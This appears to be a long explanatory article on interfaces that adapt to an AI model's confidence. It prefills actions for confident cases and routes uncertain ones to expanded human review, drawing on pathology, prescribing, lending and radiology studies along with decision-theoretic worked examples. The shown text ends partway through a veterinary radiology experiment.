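# Interfaces that adapt to AI confidence: prefilled actions for confident cases, expanded review for uncertain ones

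## What a confidence-adaptive interface does

A confidence-adaptive interface is a decision tool that changes its steps, defaults or displayed information according to a model's confidence in each case, meaning the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. When confidence is high, the user gets a short path, usually a prefilled action to confirm with a click. When confidence is low, the user gets an expanded review, with more context, options or time, or a question that has no default answer. Designers have built or proposed such tools for reading pathology slides, renewing prescriptions, labelling news articles and scheduling meetings.

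Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks to renew a prescription. A model reads the patient's record and estimates a 0.97 probability that renewal is right. The clinician opens the request and sees a form with the drug, dose and quantity already filled in and a button marked "Confirm". Approving the renewal takes one click and perhaps ten seconds, and then the next request comes up.

If the latest blood test instead shows declining kidney function, the model's estimate falls to 0.58. The clinician may never see this number, but it determines how much work the request takes. The clinician now opens the request to an empty form. Beside it, the software shows the blood results, three earlier patients with similar readings and what their doctors did, and options to renew, lower the dose, switch drugs, or call the patient in. No option is preselected, and the form will not close until the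 clinician picks one.

Real projects are close to this, and some go further. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which an AI agent processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions without a clinician reviewing each one.

### The four parts

Every such tool needs a confidence signal, a threshold, a rule that assigns the path, and a set of interface changes on each path.

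The signal is a number for each case, often the probability that the model gives its top answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) instead used the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is small when the top two answers are close and large when there is a clear favourite. Either number is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers.

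The threshold is the confidence score at which a case passes from one path to the other. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people who label news articles with AI help, proposes sending an article to human review when the model's confidence is below 0.65. It also proposes review, or showing the user the disagreement, when the model's confidence doesn't match the level of agreement among human annotators, for instance when the model is highly confident about a label on which only 60 percent of them agree. This second check can catch some confident mistakes that a confidence threshold alone would miss. The study offers the routing rule as design advice and did not test it.

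The short path usually offers a prefilled answer, which is a decision, draft or form entry that the AI completes before the person acts. Expanded review can add context, show similar past cases or list several options. The options sometimes form a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that grows as the model becomes less certain. Expanded review can also require an active choice, a step with no default in which the person must select an answer to continue.

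These additions suit different kinds of uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe, and presented them with two types of case. In one, the evidence supported several treatments and favoured none (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the model had data on too few similar patients to provide a sound basis for any answer (epistemic uncertainty). The clinicians preferred a summary of competing options in the first case, but their preference shifted toward no AI recommendation in the second. These are stated preferences about imagined screens, but they show a weakness of using a single "low confidence" path, which would treat both cases alike.

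Displaying confidence is a more modest design than adapting to it, because the user's steps stay the same whatever the confidence level is. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a common pattern in which the confidence level appears beside the prediction or over it. For example, a tool called DITTO draws a shaded area around its survival forecasts. An experiment on such a display can test whether people use the confidence level well, but not what happens when the confidence level changes the task.

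### How people respond to a machine's answer

Two biases make prefilled answers risky. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing problems it fails to flag. For example, a clinician may confirm a prescription renewal despite a blood test result in the same record that is a reason not to renew. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. A clinician who sees 20 mg in the dose field may lower it to 15 mg, when they would have entered 5 mg in an empty field.

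One of designers' two main countermeasures is abstention, in which the AI withholds its answer on a case and tells the person that it has done so. LaRocco and colleagues argue for abstention where the model lacks relevant data, reasoning that automation bias does the most damage when a recommendation has no basis. They also cite Kompa, Snoek and Beam's finding that four widely cited medical models in use could not abstain.

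A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to decide first or wait. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes one for reading knee X-rays. The reader ticks the visible features, gives a diagnosis and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then shows the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a heatmap over the image, and the reader makes a final decision. Readers followed the same steps for every AI-assisted image, so the interface did not adapt to confidence. An adaptive tool would use the forcing function only for uncertain cases, where the extra effort is most likely to be worthwhile.

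### Impetus, a working example

*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang et al., 2021) describes Impetus, a prototype that changes its behaviour at three levels of confidence. Pathologists use it to look for tumour cells in scanned lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. A slide with no tumour cells is negative. A growth larger than 2 mm counts as "macro", and two other categories cover smaller growths.

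The scans run to billions of pixels, so the software cuts each one into small patches and gives every patch a probability of tumour. A patch counts as positive above 0.5 and as uncertain between 0.25 and 0.75. The software then sorts the whole slide by applying these rules in order and stopping at the first that fits:

- More than 200 positive patches, and more than twice as many positive patches as uncertain ones: high confidence.
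- No cluster of patches that look unlike the rest of the slide: low confidence.
- More than 300 uncertain patches: low confidence.
- More than 200 positive patches: high confidence.
- Anything else: middle confidence.

| Confidence | What Impetus does | What the pathologist does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Diagnoses the slide in the background and marks it as diagnosed | Accepts by doing nothing, or reopens the slide and overwrites the result |
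| Middle | Prefills the diagnosis box | Examines the slide, then confirms or corrects the entry |
| Low | Opens the original slide with no suggestion | Diagnoses by hand |

"Confidence" here is a rule of thumb. Gu and colleagues arrived at the rules empirically, and the rules count patches; they do not estimate the probability that the diagnosis of the slide is right. Both routes to "high" also require more than 200 positive patches, which is hard to square with the paper's own account of slides that the tool confidently called negative. (A footnote says that users can easily reconfigure the rules.)

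In the bottom row of the table, the pathologist gets less help with an uncertain slide, whereas the usual pattern is to give more. The tool shows no similar cases and no list of options. It also displays no notice that it has withdrawn this help, so this is not quite abstention.

Eight pathologists from one medical centre, with 1 to 43 years of experience, tried the prototype. Each diagnosed twelve slides with Impetus and four with a basic manual viewer, then gave an interview. On low-confidence slides, they were mostly unaware of the AI and worked as usual. On high-confidence slides, they quickly confirmed the diagnosis if the AI had marked the slide as macro, but tended to examine the slide by hand if the AI had marked it as negative. The prefilled box on middle-confidence slides had no noticeable effect on the pathologists.

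The tool therefore saved time on macro tumours, where its confidence was high and pathologists needed the least help. Gu and colleagues call these the easiest type for both pathologists and AI to detect. The tool struggled with small lesions, for which pathologists said they would most value help.

Gu and colleagues saw no automation bias. They say this is because the pathologists often did not trust the model and the tool intervened less when its confidence was low. The finding is only weakly reassuring. The study relied on observation and interviews and did not compare diagnostic accuracy, nor did it evaluate how well the model performed after it was retrained on the pathologists' input. It also included only eight pathologists, and their distrust of the model makes them poor subjects for testing whether people trust it too much.

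### Confidence, risk scores and stakes

A risk score is the model's estimate that a bad outcome is present. It is easy to confuse with confidence, and a formula from Impetus shows the difference. To decide which patches to highlight, the software computes

uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − p|

where p is the probability of tumour. Uncertainty peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. A patch with p = 0.98 and a patch with p = 0.02 both come out at 0.04. Their risk scores could hardly be further apart, and the model is equally confident about both.

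Stakes, meaning the harm an error would cause, differ from both risk score and confidence. They depend on the patient and on what happens next, neither of which a tumour probability measures. If a model gives a slide a 0.02 probability of cancer, a queue sorted by risk score places it last and a confidence rule sends it down the short path. A rule based on stakes might still require a full examination, because a missed metastasis can change a patient's treatment. The pathologists who used Impetus decided by stakes. One said of the confident negatives, "I still felt like I had to look at those to confirm."

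A negative result also takes more work to confirm than a positive one, because a single tumour makes a lymph node positive, while ruling tumours out requires checking the entire slide. Gu and colleagues suggest that the tool should support a confident negative by showing the five regions where it found the likeliest signs of tumour. This expands the review of a confident case, which a rule based on confidence alone would never do.

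Prescribers also respond to the stakes. When LaRocco and colleagues asked about AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, 23.5 percent of respondents supported it for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions. Support fell to 14 percent for the same refills in medically complex patients, and to 5 percent or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. The researchers varied the drug and the patient in their question but did not include the AI's confidence.

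### Why many tools shorten only one side

A tool with two-sided routing shortens review when the AI is confident in either a "yes" or a "no", and expands it when the AI is uncertain. Many deployed tools are one-sided, shortening review for only one of those answers. Breast-screening programmes that sort mammograms by risk score shorten review of low-risk scans, and visa triage typically speeds up straightforward approvals.

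The main reason is that the two kinds of error have unequal consequences. An institution that can tolerate a wrongful approval may be unable to defend a refusal that nobody examined. In screening, a positive finding leads to further tests, so a person must be involved however confident the model is. Volume is another reason, because most people screened are healthy and most of the labour a tool could save is in the confident negatives.

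One-sided routing also makes it hard to distinguish confidence from risk. A risk score at the bottom of the scale is a confident "no", so a tool that sorts by risk alone handles those cases just as a confidence-adaptive tool would. But it gives the most scrutiny to very high scores, even though those are confident "yes" cases. Evidence from such a tool is therefore relevant to the short path for low scores, and much less so to expanded review for uncertain cases. The errors that can slip through are also lopsided, with missed disease where the short path covers negatives and wrongful grants where it covers approvals.

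### Where the idea came from

The pattern predates present-day AI. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked on top of the Outlook mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see a calendar or schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked whether to go ahead when it was in a middle range, and filled in a tentative appointment for the user to edit or save when it was high.

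One threshold separated waiting from asking, and a second separated asking from acting. Horvitz derived them from expected utility. Each action had one value if the user wanted the service and another if the user did not. The system weighted these values by their probabilities and took the action with the highest total. The thresholds could therefore change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more from inaction. Users could also set both thresholds by hand.

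LookOut handled uncertainty about the day and time separately. If it could not determine them from the message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz generalised this into a principle of "doing less" but doing it correctly under uncertainty, and Gu and colleagues based the three levels of Impetus on it. Horvitz's paper reports data on when users like to receive such offers, but it does not test whether the adaptive behaviour improved anyone's decisions. That behaviour also depended on the probability that the user wanted something, not the probability that a judgement was right.

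The other source of the idea is research on workplace automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined an earlier ten-step scale that ran from full human control to full automation. They distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer could automate each to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A confidence-adaptive interface adjusts the degree of automation, a design choice in their framework, for each case.

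Researchers dispute whether such frameworks predict what people will do. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in reply to another researcher that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance.

By 2019, large software companies had included the idea in their design manuals. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, sorted 194 guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft and found nine on confidence, including "avoid showing results when confidence is low", and eleven on offering several options. They considered many of the guidelines aspirational.

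### Two rival expectations

Supporters of the pattern expect that sparing people the easy cases will leave them more time and patience for the hard ones, where their attention is needed. There is a little direct support for using AI confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. On one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the highest accuracy came from a policy that accepted the AI's answer when the gap between its top two probabilities was wide and otherwise kept the person's answer. But the policy reused answers that participants had already given under another condition. Nobody worked with a screen that changed, and the paper presents the result only as a reference benchmark.

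Sceptics expect people to miss errors when the tool is confidently wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* acknowledges that uncertainty information cannot expose a mistake the model makes with full confidence. People may also be less watchful in those cases. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, and at 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The gap is small, and feeling sure is not the same as missing an error, but the result is consistent with the sceptics' concern.

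In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a tool sends 800 down the short path, where the model is right 95 percent of the time, and 200 to expanded review, where it is right 60 percent of the time. Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, the model makes 40 errors on the short path and 80 in expanded review. Supporters focus on the 80, which people with more time and better information might now catch, while sceptics focus on the 40, because people would have caught some of them by reading every case with ordinary care instead of being shown a prefilled answer and a "Confirm" button.

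## When adapting to confidence should help, in theory

Whether the 40 confident errors matter more than the 80 uncertain ones depends on how much harm an error does, how much effort review takes, and how many errors each kind of review catches. Decision theory combines these quantities into a threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Take a single case. The model is right with probability p, so it is wrong with probability 1 − p. A person on either path may catch a wrong answer. Let d be the extra share of wrong answers that expanded review catches compared with the short path. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the extra cost of expanded review, in the same units as L. Expanded review then saves (1 − p) × d × L on average, and it pays when

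(1 − p) × d × L > c

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = 1 − c / (d × L)

Cases with confidence below p* should get expanded review, and those above it should take the short path. The threshold rises when errors do more harm or when expanded review catches more of them, and it falls when review takes more time. If c is larger than d × L, which can happen when reviewers catch too few errors, p* is negative and expanded review isn't worthwhile for any case, however uncertain the model is.

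*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits the basic version of this rule to Chow, who in 1970 considered a classifier that incurs a fixed penalty for withholding an answer. The classifier should withhold its answer whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. Chow's rule has no d because the penalty is the same whatever happens to the case afterwards. A confidence-adaptive interface needs d because a person looks at the case on both paths, and the benefit comes from the difference between the two looks.

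The formula leaves out the harm done when reviewers overturn right answers, which they sometimes do and which a longer review gives them more opportunity to do. If expanded review leads reviewers to overturn an extra share f of the right answers, its benefit shrinks by p × f × L. At p = 0.98, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small f can cancel the gain.

The cost of review also changes during the day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a system in which a language model answers some queries and passes others to a queue of experts. They assumed that experts are always right and that nobody checks the answers the system accepts. The best confidence threshold for accepting an answer is then one minus the ratio of the cost of adding a case to the queue to the cost of an error. Adding a case delays later ones, and that delay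 is part of its cost, so the threshold changes with the backlog. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer whatever its confidence. The system can therefore treat two identical cases differently because one arrived at a busier time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool handles 1,000 cases. The model is confident about 700 of them and wrong on 2 percent of those. It is uncertain about the other 300 and wrong on 25 percent of those. That makes 14 + 75 = 89 wrong answers before anyone reviews them.

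| Type of review | Minutes per case | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform review of every case | 5 | 80% |
| Short path | 1 | 30% |
| Expanded review | 8 | 85% |

Uniform review takes 5,000 minutes and leaves 17.8 errors. The adaptive tool takes 3,100 minutes, with 700 on the short path and 2,400 in expanded review. It leaves 21.05 errors, with 9.8 among the confident cases and 11.25 among the uncertain ones. It saves 1,900 minutes but lets through 3.25 more errors.

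Suppose an uncaught error does as much harm as 200 lost minutes. Here d is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 and c is 8 − 1 = 7 minutes, so p* = 1 − 7 / (0.55 × 200), or about 0.94. The confident group, at 0.98, is above this threshold and the uncertain group, at 0.75, is well below it, so the tool assigns both groups to the right path. Counting both review time and the harm from errors, the total is 7,310 minutes for the adaptive tool and 8,560 for uniform review. The adaptive tool has the lower total until an uncaught error does as much harm as about 585 lost minutes. Beyond that, the harm from its 3.25 extra errors outweighs the time it saves.

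The tool's advantage comes entirely from the confident cases, where it saves 2,800 minutes but lets through 7 more errors than uniform review would. Counting each error as 200 minutes, that is a net gain of 1,400 minutes. On the uncertain cases, the tool takes 900 minutes more than uniform review and catches 3.75 more errors. Those errors count for only 750 minutes, so expanded review has a net loss of 150 minutes. The design with the lowest total, 7,160 minutes, would keep the short path for confident cases and give the rest an ordinary five-minute review.

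The threshold formula misses this because it compares expanded review only with the short path, not with ordinary review. Any improvement on the hard cases depends on how many more errors reviewers catch in the extra minutes. In the example, three more minutes raise the catch rate by only five percentage points. For the adaptive tool to leave no more errors than uniform review, expanded review would have to catch 89 percent of errors instead of 85.

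Suppose the error rate in the confident group rises to 10 percent and nobody notices, perhaps because a laboratory has changed its equipment or a new kind of applicant has started using the service. The model's confidence is still 0.98, so these cases still take the short path. They now contain 70 errors, and reviewers miss 49 of them. The adaptive tool leaves 60.25 errors in total, while uniform review leaves 29. At 200 minutes per error, uniform review comes out 4,350 minutes ahead.

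A much smaller drift would reverse the ranking. The two approaches tie when the confident group is wrong about 3.8 percent of the time, so the adaptive tool loses its advantage if that group's error rate nearly doubles. Such a change is hard to detect because errors in this group are rare.

### Calibration and how it fails

The threshold rule treats the model's stated confidence as a true probability. To check whether this is accurate, developers sort cases with known answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. A common summary, expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

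Before the drift, the example's model has a calibration error of zero. Afterwards, the error is 0.08 for the 700 confident cases and zero for the others, for an average of 0.056. All of the error is in the group that gets the least review, though the average looks modest. A single average can't show whether miscalibration occurs where it would change anyone's path.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and withheld answers when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. In a tool that answers "yes" or "no", this would mean one confidence threshold for "yes" and another for "no". Separate thresholds also suit cases where a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" do different amounts of harm.

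Developers can often repair poor calibration by fitting a curve that maps the model's raw scores to observed accuracy. The curve can be wrong if incoming cases start to differ from those used to fit it, and developers need new cases with known answers to check.

Routing also requires the model to give its wrong answers lower confidence scores than its right ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. The example's model is right on 911 of 1,000 cases. If it reported a confidence of 0.911 for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the tool would have no basis for routing any case differently from another.

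### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers judge it by coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that rejecting more cases can lower the risk but also lowers coverage.

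To draw a risk–coverage curve, researchers rank the cases from most to least confident. They accept the first case, then the first two, and so on, recording the coverage and risk at each step. The example gives two points on the curve, with 2 percent risk at 70 percent coverage and 8.9 percent at full coverage. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, also reports the risk at 80 and 90 percent coverage, which is more useful for choosing a threshold. In a confidence-adaptive interface, coverage is the share of cases on the short path, so the threshold also determines how much work the tool saves.

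*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, a mistake among the answers the system has accepted. On the short path, a person can still catch the mistake, so selective risk measures all the errors that reach the "Confirm" button, including any that the person then catches.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real models with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The example's tool is 91.1 percent accurate, so with an ideal ranking it could accept 911 cases without error. Its actual ranking has 14 errors in the top 700. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes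 changes in the data.

Their most practical finding is that the usual recalibration methods do little to improve the curve, because they stretch or squeeze the confidence scale but rarely change the order of the cases. If a tool sends its most confident 70 percent of cases down the short path, recalibration leaves nearly every case on the same path. Recalibration does help a tool that uses p*, because p* is a probability and the scores have to be on the same scale. A better ranking requires better signals, for instance from several models or more information about each case.

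Language models that decide for themselves when to abstain may be worse at this. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical language models, annotators judged that a clinician would hold off answering 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. The sample is small, but a tool that used those abstentions to trigger expanded review would have missed 33 of the 38 cases that needed it.

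### Learning to defer

Selective prediction depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong, whereas learning to defer also takes the person into account. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the first version of learning to defer, and describes its central idea as including the human expert's decisions in the cost function, the quantity to be minimised in training. Some methods train the model and the routing rule together, and others fit a routing rule to a model that is already trained.

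The two methods can assign the same case differently. If a model is 90 percent likely to be right about a rash and the dermatologist is 97 percent likely, learning to defer may give the case to the dermatologist, even though the model is confident. If the model is 60 percent likely to be right about a rare disease and the available doctor only 50 percent, the case may stay with the model. A tool built this way adapts to the expected difference between model and person, of which confidence is only one part. Its developers also need records of how people decided on similar cases, which many organisations don't have.

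Both methods decide who gets the case, but in most confidence-adaptive interfaces, a person makes every decision and the AI assists. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied this arrangement for yes-or-no decisions. They build on earlier work by two of them, which showed that even when the AI's confidence is calibrated, a rational person who trusts the AI more when its confidence is higher may be unable to reach the best decisions.

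How a person should use the AI's confidence also depends on what they already believe. Corvelo Benz and colleagues consider a condition they call perfect alignment, in which a positive outcome never becomes less likely as the person's confidence in it or the AI's confidence in it rises. Under that condition, the best policy is to act when the AI's confidence passes a threshold, with a separate threshold for each level of the person's own confidence. For example, a doctor who doubts that a patient has an infection should require a higher score from the AI before starting treatment than a doctor who already suspects one.

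One experiment tested learning algorithms on records from two earlier studies, one with 703 participants who predicted the result of a card game and one with 471 who judged paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and census data. Algorithms that relied on a consistent relation between AI confidence and outcomes made fewer serious mistakes while learning than a baseline, except on the census task. The experiment replayed recorded data, so it didn't test an interface or show that people can learn the same policy.

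A single p* in a confidence-adaptive interface is therefore a compromise between users. A specialist and a trainee who see the same case at 0.95 confidence may need different paths. The tool could prompt users for their own view first, but that step would use up much of the time the short path saves.

### A less accurate model can support people better

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that a team choosing between two models for such a tool can be wrong to pick the more accurate one. The paper studies metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

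An AI with informative confidence can help a person more than a more accurate AI whose confidence is uninformative. As a simplified example, suppose a person and an AI are each right 55 percent of the time, and the AI's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The person can accept every confident answer and decide the remaining 45 percent of cases alone. If the person does as well on those cases as on the rest, the pair gets 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80 percent, right. If the AI is instead right 66 percent of the time but its confidence is uninformative, the person does best by always following it, which gives 66 percent.

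Li and Steyvers derived the general formula and then ran an online experiment with 110 people. Participants watched dots in four colours move down the screen for three seconds and had to name the most common colour. That colour had 150 dots, and each of the others had 100. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. The screen showed the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs.

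| AI accuracy | AI metacognitive sensitivity | Human accuracy before advice | Human accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate, yet people who worked with it reached 78 percent accuracy, significantly higher than people who worked with the three more accurate AIs whose confidence was less informative. According to the theory, this advantage disappears if the person is only guessing, because they should then always follow the AI, and only the AI's accuracy matters.

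The experiment tested the confidence signal, not an interface that adapts to it. Everyone saw the AI's confidence on every trial, in the same layout, after making a first guess. Participants also learned the right answer each time, so they could find out how reliable a given confidence score was, but few workplaces offer that feedback. Each AI had only 21 to 23 participants, and a sensitivity of 0.99 is close to the maximum, so the last two rows show what is possible rather than what a team should expect from an ordinary model.

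### Errors on the short path stay unseen

A confidence-adaptive tool's own records are a poor guide to how often its prefilled answers are wrong, because a click on "Confirm" shows only that the person agreed.

In the worked example, reviewers correct 30 percent of the 14 errors on the short path, or 4.2 of them. The log therefore shows corrections on 0.6 percent of cases, while the true error rate is 2 percent. After the drift, there are 70 errors. If reviewers were as careful as before, they would correct 21, and an attentive manager might notice the increase. But months of nearly perfect prefilled answers may have made them less careful. If they now catch only 6 percent of errors, they again correct 4.2, and the log shows the same correction rate as before the drift.

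Saketos and colleagues describe a stricter form of the problem, in which nobody reviews accepted answers. Their system learns whether an answer was right only after an expert has reviewed it. If a few lucky early results make one confidence level look more accurate than it is, the system accepts answers at that level, collects no further evidence about them, and can't correct its estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The proof assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes, so it doesn't apply when accuracy drifts.

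Waiting for real outcomes solves the problem only in some fields. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a lender learns whether a customer defaults only if it grants the loan. If a confident model prefills a refusal and the loan officer confirms it, the lender will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

The remedy is to give a random sample of short-path cases a full review. The sample has to be random because extra checks on uncertain cases don't reveal errors in the confident ones. The auditor should also not see the prefilled answer, because it may lead them to repeat the reviewer's mistake.

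In the example, auditing 100 short-path cases with the eight-minute review would take 700 extra minutes, more than a third of the time the tool saves. The audit would find about 1.7 errors before the drift and 8.5 after it, which would be a clear warning. Smaller changes are harder to see. At the 3.8 percent error rate where uniform review becomes the better choice, the audit would find about 3.2 errors, but it would also find three or more about a quarter of the time if the model hadn't drifted. The team would have to combine several audits to detect a change that small, and the extra errors would continue in the meantime.

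### Who bears the burden of uncertainty

The calculations so far count total errors and minutes, but not how they are distributed among people. Models tend to be less certain about people who are rare in their training data. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from two groups of 500, and the model is uncertain about 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Even with the same threshold for everyone, people in the second group are twice as likely to go through the slower process.

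*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of treating such cases and examines them under UK law. In selective abstention, the tool withholds uncertain predictions and the person decides alone. In selective friction, the tool shows every prediction and adds a yellow flag to uncertain ones. Both measure uncertainty with entropy, which, like the formula in Impetus, peaks at a probability of 0.5. Both therefore adapt to confidence rather than predicted risk.

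Sargeant and colleagues object to abstention mainly because it creates two tracks. Suppose two loan applicants are equally likely to repay, but one has a thin credit history because of past exclusion from lending. That applicant waits longer and depends more on the judgement of whichever loan officer gets the file, while the other gets a fast decision with AI support. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to explain why it hadn't chosen a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using friction.

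Friction keeps everyone in the same process, and Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer, but they are much less sure that it leads to better decisions. They worry most that when the model tentatively predicts an applicant will repay, the officer will take the yellow flag as a reason for doubt and refuse the loan. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage. A small group of decision makers outperformed the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

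Warnings may also have little effect. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score at sentencing if five written warnings accompanied it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the score and may anchor on it anyway. The warnings went with every report, so the case is only indirect evidence about flags that appear on uncertain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues used legal sources and hypothetical models and did not test either design on users.

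Expanded review can be a burden, but it can also help someone whose prefilled answer is a wrongful refusal, and some groups may get too little of it. A model can be well calibrated over the whole population and overconfident about one part of it. Suppose that 600 of the 700 confident cases in the example come from a majority group with 6 errors, and 100 come from a minority group with 8. The overall error rate is still 2 percent, matching the model's confidence. For the minority group it is 8 percent, so the true probability of a right answer is 0.92, below the threshold of 0.94, yet the tool sends all 100 of these people down the short path. An audit will reveal this only if it samples enough cases from the minority group.

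### What people do when the AI abstains

Most estimates of the benefit of abstention come from simulations. Researchers collect the AI's answer and a person's independent answer on every case. They use the AI's answer, or the person's AI-assisted answer, when the model is confident, and the person's unaided answer when it abstains. This lets them try hundreds of thresholds on the same data without recruiting anyone new.

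*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method assumes people who learn that the AI has abstained decide exactly as they would with no AI. But a doctor told that the AI has withheld its answer may take this as a sign that the case is unusual or that the model found nothing worth reporting. Someone who has just confirmed twenty prefilled answers may also approach the next case differently from someone who has been working without help. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption and found that abstention changed the kind of errors clinicians made.

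The worked example depends on the same assumption. Suppose expanded review withholds the model's answer, and the 85 percent catch rate comes from people who worked without AI. If that rate fell below about 77 percent after people were told that the model had abstained, uniform review would be better even with perfectly calibrated confidence and no drift.

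## Experiments on prefilled answers

The worked example assumed that people catch 30 percent of errors on the short path and 80 percent when they give every case an ordinary review. Experiments can show whether people check less when an answer is already filled in, and why.

A clinician who opens a renewal form with the wrong dose already filled in could plausibly accept it for three reasons. They may anchor on the prefilled dose. They may suspect it is wrong but leave it, because confirming takes one click and changing it means looking something up and typing. Or they may assume the dose is safe because the tool fills in a form only when its confidence is high. This last inference makes sense only if the tool leaves some forms blank, as a confidence-adaptive interface does.

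Each reason needs a different remedy and a different experiment. Researchers would isolate anchoring by keeping the form the same and varying whether people see the AI's answer before they decide. They would isolate effort by showing everyone the same answer and varying the work needed to reject it. They would isolate the inference that a prefilled answer is safe by giving two groups the same prefilled case, with one group using a tool that prefills everything and the other using a tool that prefills only when it is confident.

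### Seeing the AI's answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight answered first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

The AI estimated the likelihood that each finding was present, and a red triangle flagged any finding at 0.6 or above. The paper calls this likelihood "AI confidence", but it is a risk score. The triangle was the only part of the screen that adapted to it. The AI's answers were never prefilled, and every answer started at "No" for both groups.

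| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported as present | 7% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
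| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two-point gap in the first row understates the effect, because only about 7 percent of the findings were present and most answers were easy negatives on which everyone agreed. The effect is easier to see near the 0.6 line. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20 percent of findings that scored just below the line and 48 percent of those just above it. In the other group, the share rose from 25 to 40 percent.

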